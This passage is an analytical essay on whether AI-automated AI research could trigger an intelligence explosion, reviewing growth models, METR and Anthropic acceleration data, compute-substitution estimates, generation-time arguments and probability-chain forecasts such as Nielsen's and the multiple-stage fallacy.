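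This only partly answers Naam. A loop at a fifth of the required strength could double in strength and still be too weak. Todd's extrapolation also assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, but the easiest tasks were probably automated first. Because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, outsiders can't judge how strong METR's reassurance or warning is.

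Salvaggio objects that many recent gains have come from training on work that a program can check. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so scores could rise twice as fast without the models improving at the parts of research that a program can't check. If many copies of one model lack the diversity that he thinks recursive improvement needs, the white paper's "millions of top human researchers" would contribute much less than would be expected from their number.

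Anthropic's answer about incremental work is stronger here. If most AI research consists of measurable improvements, a limited range of ideas may be enough. Anthropic's records give this some support, since staff merged code, fixed training runs and completed experiments faster. But METR considers it uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader real-world ability, and the tests of agents on open-ended research questions are another reason for caution.

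### A higher speed or a rising one

Anthropic's staff are improving its models faster than they used to, and AI is probably the main reason. This is successful self-improvement, even though Claude doesn't do the work alone. But compounding requires the speed to keep rising, and METR's main figure only compares progress before and after October 2025.

Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before the change and by 19 points in the year after it. The following year will also bring about 19 points if the speedup happened once, or about 36 if the speed nearly doubles again. Both cases fit the same before-and-after comparison, and they would be difficult to tell apart with only one year of later data and such a wide range of estimates. METR believes other factors mattered more in late 2025, which suggests that AI's contribution has grown since then, but not that each improvement is leading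 to a larger one.

Anthropic's models are increasingly close to the top scores on its benchmarks, so the index could level off even if progress kept accelerating. Anthropic could learn more by giving some teams an older Claude for several months and comparing their progress with that of teams using the newest one. The difference would show how much the better model contributes, and repeating the comparison with later models would show whether that contribution was growing.

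METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute may still have been growing. Anthropic has not run its research with compute and the number of researchers held fixed, so we can't tell from its records whether progress under those conditions would keep accelerating, as a software-driven explosion requires, or hold steady or slow down.

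## Growth models: whether each improvement makes the next one faster

Nobody has tested whether AI research would keep accelerating with compute and staff held fixed. Some researchers have tried to work out the answer using mathematical models of economic growth. They assume that AI will do all of AI research, or a growing share of it, and calculate whether the improvements it makes would compound.

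### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only that self-improving AI would then quickly become several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even doubling every two years takes twenty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

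Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, so companies had to put in far more labour and money to keep that pace. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

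Ideas for improving AI will probably get harder to find, but this slows progress only if research effort grows more slowly than the difficulty. In the chip industry, effort grew fast enough to keep the pace of progress steady for four decades. Self-improving AI would supply more research effort as it improved, so the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, like the waiting time that limits even a thousand fast copies of a researcher. He notes that mining, chip factories and power stations can't all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AI researchers can run smaller experiments, design better ones or improve the harness around a model, and that a bottleneck stops progress only if it blocks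 every such route. This is a good answer about factories, since better software can run on existing chips. It is weaker for experiments, since most of these routes need some.

Growth can also run into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly creates more heat. Thorstad also cites world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord accepts that some limit would end any explosion, but points out that growth could cover many orders of magnitude first. Software could also keep improving after chips reach their limit, though it may have lower ceilings of its own, set by a shortage of suitable training data or by the best that neural networks can do.

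Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chess result, however, depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic in a player's strength. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly on that scale, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. Ord concludes that progress in computer chess could equally be described as linear or exponential. The same ambiguity makes it hard to say what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean, which is one reason growth models usually measure something else.

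Finally, Thorstad thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, but Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and many people more intelligent than him couldn't have designed a computer. Bostrom suggests that engineers might quickly improve the first brain emulation, or make an AI more capable by training it on a whole library. Thorstad finds both plausible, but neither shows that the gains would continue for long.

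This criticism is convincing against the claim that growth would continue until AI was thousands of times more intelligent than people. *rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in defence of the hypothesis, replies partly by separating a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version has better support and would be nearly as worrying for safety. We also need an equation to work out how fast AI would improve, which we can't do just by demanding strong evidence.

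### The growth equation

The standard equation describes efficiency, A, the amount of research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Ord derives it from a model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Suppose AI does all the research and its computing power, C, is fixed.

1. The number of AI researchers is L = C × A. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many.
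2. Research effort grows in proportion to L^λ, where λ is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers get 2^0.8, or about 1.74 times, as much done.
3. Ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, where β measures how quickly the difficulty rises.
4. Together, these make the percentage growth rate proportional to A^λ × A^−β, or A^(λ − β).
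5. Multiplying by A gives the absolute rate of growth:

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

The constant k includes the fixed computing power. If λ is greater than β, then r is above 1 and the gain from having more researchers outweighs the loss from ideas becoming harder to find.

The value of λ depends partly on how useful copies are. Salvaggio argues that copies lack diversity, which would lower λ. In a discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, one of its authors gives a reason to expect a higher value. A company that hires a thousand more engineers has to accept less and less talented ones, whereas every copy of a talented researcher is as good as the original.

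In the table below, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| | r = 0.5 (β = 1.3) | r = 1 (β = 0.8) | r = 1.5 (β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second doubling | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.71 years |
| Third doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 1 year | 0.25 years |
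| Time to grow about 1,000-fold | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| In the long run | Grows ever more slowly in percentage terms | Grows exponentially | Becomes infinite after 3.4 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Thorstad's examples from drugs, farming and chips are evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion fails for this reason only if β is at least as large as λ. He rightly warns that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement, but growth in the number of researchers also compounds over those cycles.

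Whether r is above or below 1 makes a large difference in the long run but a much smaller one over a limited range. If the first doubling takes the same time in both cases, a thousandfold rise takes about 14 years when r is 0.9 and about 7.5 years when r is 1.1. Only the second case is an explosion by the usual mathematical definition, but people living through the first few years would have trouble telling the two apart.

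Ord also notes that this equation describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. A company whose AI became a thousand times as efficient could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they wouldn't necessarily be more intelligent. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Efficiency and capability

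The standard equation implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the equation is right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, so quality and quantity remain interchangeable within each task.

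A software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If AI could do half of the research tasks and people had to do the rest, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most about six times what people could produce alone. This estimate uses Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on some tasks makes up for a lack of progress on others. Under the same assumption, the limit would be about 370 times if AI could do 90% of the tasks. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over tasks that previously required people.

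Greater capability alone can't produce an intelligence explosion either. Suppose a company's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If the AI learns to do more kinds of task but doesn't become more efficient, those 1,000 researchers have to cover more work. The company's total output can never exceed that of its human staff plus 1,000 more researchers.

Each condition has its own returns ratio, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. This ratio differs from Ord's exponent r, but the threshold is 1 for both. In the equation above, the returns ratio is λ/β, which is 0.62, 1 and 2.7 for the three columns of the table.

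Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio by comparing two growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has thus doubled 1.33 times for every 1.24 doublings of staff, a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, doubling the research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the process going.

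The capability ratio relies on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The calculation counts only the 46% of the growth that another study attributes to better software, because an explosion would have to happen without more compute.

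| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. In 37% of them, there was no explosion because only efficiency fell short. Only capability fell short in 7%, and both did in another 7%. The other 49% produced an explosion, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of one, since the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

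The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. One reason is that time horizons have been growing much faster than efficiency. Another is that human-only tasks delay all the others, so shrinking their share raises the limit on research output more than proportionally. At the central estimates, doubling the research cuts the human-only share to about two-fifths of what it was and raises the limit about elevenfold. But a higher limit only increases output if the company has enough AI labour to reach it.

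Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of the rate of efficiency progress. The most relevant uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and suggests that AI becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, suggests a gain of only about 9% a year. They retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as compute grows.

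If the lowest figure were right, the efficiency ratio would be only about 0.1. That would be too pessimistic if the figure left out recent reductions in the cost of running models. But it is a serious reason to doubt the higher estimates, which come from a period when compute was growing quickly, whereas compute would stay the same in a software-driven explosion.

The capability estimate may also be too optimistic because METR's tasks are only a sample of software and research work, and nobody knows whether the lengths of real AI research tasks follow the same pattern. Ord points out that an AI's time horizon could become infinite without the AI matching human intelligence, because an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI completes tasks of the tested kind without failing. An AI could work reliably for weeks on well-defined tasks and still choose poor research questions.

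### Other estimates of the returns

Other researchers have estimated how much better software gets when research effort doubles, mostly based on how much less compute is needed over time to get the same result. Tadepalli lists several of these estimates.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
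| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so these studies don't settle which side of the threshold AI research is on. The second estimate for computer vision comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. These probabilities are largely judgements, because the explosion would also depend on how far software can improve before reaching its limits.

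The same calculation gives a returns ratio of about 5 for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort must have grown about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, to offset the fall in productivity. Thorstad uses chips as an example of declining productivity, but they also show that research can become much less productive while its returns stay well above the threshold. This doesn't mean chips will set off an explosion, since new ones need factories and large investments as well as ideas.

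These ratios all depend on the measure of research effort. Tadepalli counts staff, but AI companies have also used more and more compute for experiments. If total research input had grown threefold a year, the central estimate for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. Tadepalli says the model leaves out experimental compute and calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

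An AI company with many researchers but little compute could plan its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using twice as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 1. If they use more than twice as much, it is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. If they use less than twice as much, it is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

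The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute matters because AI could supply a huge amount of labour while compute stayed fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour could keep raising research output without limit, but if it is below 1, the fixed compute would cap that output. Progress would then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

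Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for four AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, for a total of 27 yearly observations. They compared how compute per employee changed with how wages changed relative to the cost of renting chips. They got two opposite results:

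- When they counted research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies would use about six times as much compute per employee. This makes compute and labour strong substitutes.
- When they counted the number of large experiments that the compute could support, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It makes experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

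The second calculation assumes that an experiment teaches researchers little unless it is close in size to the company's largest models. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. In the companies' records, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages and the companies bought far more of it, which looks as if they were substituting compute for researchers. But the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages and the companies kept paying for such experiments, which looks as if they need both researchers and large experiments.

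Both estimates rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this practically assumes a constant number of large experiments, which could badly distort the second result. The first result is also less secure than it appears. Whitfill and Wu call their checks qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices another way, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity below 1 would mean that compute and labour are complements.

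Davidson offers the best argument against the second result. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers have been able to run ever fewer experiments near the largest scale. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it hasn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because extra staff couldn't have made up for the missing experiments if the elasticity were that low, but it doesn't rule out an elasticity somewhat below 1.

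When the value is below 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the ceiling. The figures below use the formula in Forethought's note and assume that compute and labour matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the current speed |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
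| 1 or above | No maximum |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, research could reach only roughly six times its current speed. Davidson thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that the manufacturing estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply labour by many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more intelligent or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

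These are good reasons not to apply the manufacturing figure directly, but they don't establish the higher one. Davidson's range also rests on his judgement that a maximum speed below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He based this partly on talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. He then works back from this informed guess about the maximum speed to the elasticity. His overall estimate is a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

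Later evidence hasn't resolved the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the work at these companies. Anthropic's progress has since become roughly twice as fast. This doesn't show which elasticity is right, because even the manufacturing elasticity would allow a sixfold speed-up. Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains depend on scale, which suggests that compute may matter in ways that more researchers can't replace.

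*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by letting other inputs grow. Its model connects software research with research in other sectors and with the wider economy. Better technology in one sector helps research in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in the other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances quickly enough. So limited compute could prevent an explosion based on software alone without preventing one in which AI also helped to produce more compute.

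### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as though every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. But a better training method doesn't speed up an AI company's research until someone uses it to train a new model. Ord notes that generation time, the time from one AI system to the successor it helped to build, varies enormously. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, improving a model's basic training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

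*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942, to show how much the time between generations matters. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons that can split further atoms. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, so it grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the team shut it down. It was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown 16,000-fold in under two seconds.

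Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that finite improvements, however large, can't make ability infinite by a given date unless infinitely many generations fit in before then. If each generation takes six months, only ten fit into five years. If ability starts at 2 and squares with each generation, it will exceed 10³⁰⁰ after those five years but still be finite.

Ord proves that growth without bound in finite time happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

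- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to more than any fixed limit.

The first condition requires generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for all the generations to fit into a finite period. The series in Chalmers's speed explosion (two years, one year, half a year and so on) meets it because it adds up to four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff reached the same series in 1985 by supposing that AI researchers kept doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the generations instead took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, generation time would shrink too slowly. About 12,000 generations would fit into the first ten years, but no finite period would be long enough for all of them.

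Gains can shrink and still meet the second condition if they don't shrink too quickly. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually add up to more than any limit, but the halving gains in Chalmers's example do not.

Generation time almost certainly can't fall to zero, because training and testing a new model takes time. Suppose ability doubles with each generation and the generation times again start at two years, one year and half a year, but training always takes at least a fixed minimum time.

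| Time since the start | No minimum | Minimum of 3 months | Minimum of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times | 64 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times | 256 times |

A minimum doubling time keeps ability finite, but with a minimum of three months, ability would still grow 16-fold every year. All three cases would look the same for the first three and a half years.

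Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several stages. Progress would accelerate as AI took over more of the research and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, progress might continue at a steady but much higher exponential rate, and it would eventually level off at some limit. This growth would never be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but ability could rise by many orders of magnitude.

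The theorem also makes it harder to interpret recent data. An AI's ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on for ever, without becoming infinite at any date, even though the growth equation would suggest from those first three months that it was heading for infinity. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out singular growth, because they don't show how the process will behave later. An estimated return above 1 is still some evidence of acceleration. Ord suggests that governments could also require AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much faster the loop could become.

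AI progress could be dangerously fast even if the pace rose only once and then stayed constant. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress.

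## Nielsen's multiplication of the probabilities

Growth models estimate what would happen once AI does the research, but not how likely AI is to get that far. Michael Nielsen put the whole chain into one calculation. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, takes three steps from a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
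- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far surpass people.
- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition, which is what Vinge means by the Singularity.

On this account, C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does. The probability of C is therefore

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B),

where p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. Nielsen doesn't choose one value for each step. He gives the range that he thinks a reasonable person could defend, and a narrower range for someone with moderate views.

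| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| p(B given A) | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| p(C given B) | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| All three steps | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

Only A and B concern an intelligence explosion. Multiplying their probabilities, without C, gives ranges of 1% to 81% and 4% to 64%. Step B includes successful and compounding self-improvement, as well as self-understanding if an explosion needs it.

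Nielsen avoids extreme values because he thinks nobody understands the brain or AI well enough to justify them. Anyone who gave A a probability of 1% would be claiming a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing. People also tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

A reader objected that this reasoning would give a respectable probability to any claim we know little about, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen answered that we can give a very low probability to a teapot orbiting Saturn, because few spacecraft have gone there and engineers control their weight too tightly for anyone to hide a teapot aboard. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't justify 10% as the lower limit for A or B. The limits are Nielsen's own judgements. The calculation is more useful as a challenge to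 people who call the Singularity nonsense, since they have to say which step they consider so improbable, and why.

The lower limit for A is harder to defend now than it was in 2011. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin considers it plausible that AI research and development will be fully automated in 2028, though he thinks it could take until the mid-2030s. If A has a 90% chance, the wide range for A and B together becomes 9% to 81%, and nearly all the remaining disagreement is about B.

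### Why each step must assume the earlier ones

The formula works only if forecasters estimate each probability as if the earlier steps have already happened. They can easily forget this and judge each step as it looks today.

For example, suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to engineer. If it is easy, each of the three conditions for an intelligence explosion has a 90% chance of holding. If it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, then, each condition has a 50% chance. But if human-level AI arrives, AI was probably easy to engineer, which makes the other conditions more likely too.

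| Condition | Chance when judged alone | Chance given the earlier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 50% | 50% |
| Self-understanding | 50% | 82% |
| Successful self-improvement | 50% | 89% |
| All three | 12.5% | 36.5% |

Treating the conditions as independent makes their combined probability about a third of what it should be, and the error grows with the number of conditions. With ten conditions like these, the correct probability is about 17%, but multiplying ten 50% chances gives 0.1%.

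A later step can also become less probable if we assume that the earlier ones have happened. If human-level AI arrived only after researchers had used up most of the easy ideas, its arrival would be a reason to expect slower progress afterwards.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%.

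In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate the general mistake of splitting an event into many stages, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them into a tiny total. He thinks Silver probably pictured the last stages as they looked in 2015, rather than as they would look if Trump had already got through the first four. Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages have happened find this difficult, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

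Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same result. The Arbital entry *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

The number of stages also matters, because people are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%, and twenty to about 1%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages. The markets' figure for Trump's last two stages corresponded to roughly 90% and 80%, probabilities that Yudkowsky says would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

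Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. A single failed forecast is weak support for such a broad rule, and he accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015. Nielsen had also suggested a way to catch the error. A reader had complained that one could push the total down by adding steps to his argument indefinitely, each with a range of 10% to 90%. Nielsen replied that splitting a step correctly can't change its probability. Suppose someone adds four stages between building a human-level machine and letting it run freely, and gives each a 50% chance. The product is one in sixteen, which implies a chance of about 94% that people who built the machine would keep it locked up. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked up for long, so at least some of the 50% figures must be too low.

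### A 2023 estimate of 0.4%

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who led AI work at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, used ten steps to estimate the chance of "transformative" AI by 2043. They meant AI that could do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
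| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 for an hour's worth of human work | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
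| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Even if the first three steps were certain, the product of the other seven probabilities would be about 10%. The last five steps alone reduce the product by more than 60%, although each has a probability of at least 70%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a low figure. They tried to avoid the fallacy by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. For example, they said their 46% for chips and electricity would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the world was already on course for transformative AI.

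They were less successful at allowing for other routes. Success at one step can make up for failure at another, since better algorithms need fewer chips and a more capable AI can manage with cruder robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average. Each number has a 50% chance of being above its own average, and multiplying those chances gives one in 32. The correct answer is about 50%, because a high number can offset a low one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their cost estimate already covered a wide range of computing needs. That accounts for the trade-off between algorithms and chips, but not for every trade-off between steps.

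The most important missing route is AI research done by AI. If AI automated much of that research, it could help with algorithms, chips and robots at once. Sanders expected AI to speed up research roughly in line with existing trends, and thought that a rapid take-off would require much more capable systems. The 0.4% estimate therefore partly assumes that no intelligence explosion happens before 2043, so it can't be evidence against one. The estimate also requires more than an intelligence explosion does, since software could improve itself without robots.

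The 16% probability for the cost step already looks too low. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis which found that AI completes the tasks in METR's tests at about 3% of the cost of human work. These are software tasks that AI can already do, so its relative cost for other work could be different. But even raising the cost step to 90% would increase the total probability only to 2.2%.

### What listing the steps is good for

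The best defence of the method is that a reader who thinks 16% is too low can change it and see how much the result moves, which a bare estimate of 0.4% would not allow. This defence holds even if the result is wrong.

Jeff Kaufman had made a similar calculation about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called it a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman defended himself in a blog post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, while accepting that people can misuse the method. His list of steps had allowed earlier readers to make specific criticisms, after which he removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed and lowered the probability that something unlisted would go wrong. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, said that its top forecasters used the method all the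 time.

The steps have to be defined precisely, though. The critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could not tell what their 60% for algorithms referred to, because an inefficient algorithm might be good enough with a vast amount of computing power. Two people who understand a step differently may give it the same probability without agreeing on how likely any particular event is.

### Other routes to an intelligence explosion

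The three conditions describe one route, in which a human-level AI comes to understand itself and then improves itself successfully. If the first condition has an 80% chance, the second a 50% chance given the first, and the third a 40% chance given both, this route has a 16% chance. But an explosion might also happen in other ways.

An AI could be worse than people at most work but as good as them at AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the white paper that Hinton and Bengio co-wrote, gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. AI research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. But agents' weak results on open-ended research are a reason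 for caution. Wiblin says that nobody yet knows how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself without help.

A human-level AI might also improve itself without self-understanding, by testing changes and keeping the ones that work, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on a small scale.

People and AI could also improve models together, with people supplying the judgement or understanding that the AI lacks. The four cases below don't overlap, so their contributions can be added. All the figures are illustrative.

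| Case | Chance of this case | Chance of an explosion in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI that understands itself | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Human-level AI that doesn't understand itself | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| AI below human level overall but as good as people at AI research | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Weaker AI that works with people | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 28% |

The other routes raise the total from 16% to 28%. Eight points of that increase come from AI that doesn't understand itself, and anyone who considers self-understanding necessary would remove them. The last case has a low chance of an explosion because people would still limit the speed of the work.

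People could also help in the other cases. If human researchers supplied some of the understanding that a human-level AI lacked, the chance of an explosion in the second row might rise from 20% to 30%, which would bring the total to 32%. All of these routes still require improvements that succeed and compound. With the figures in the table, the total could not exceed 40%, however the probability was divided among the four cases.

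Collaboration may also be a stage on the way to full automation. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 17 of the 25 researchers they interviewed described a similar progression, in which AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs the whole research cycle. One professor expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once they became the bottleneck. If this is right, each stage makes the next more likely, and treating the stages as independent would again make the overall probability too low. But Field and colleagues drew some of the 182 researchers they invited from people who had written about the subject, and those who agreed to take part may have found the idea more plausible than others do.

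Listing routes can also mislead, because someone who wants an explosion to look likely can keep adding them, just as a sceptic can keep adding stages. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, if they are independent. But if all ten depend on improvements compounding, and that has a 40% chance, the total can't exceed 40%.

### When a story hides its steps

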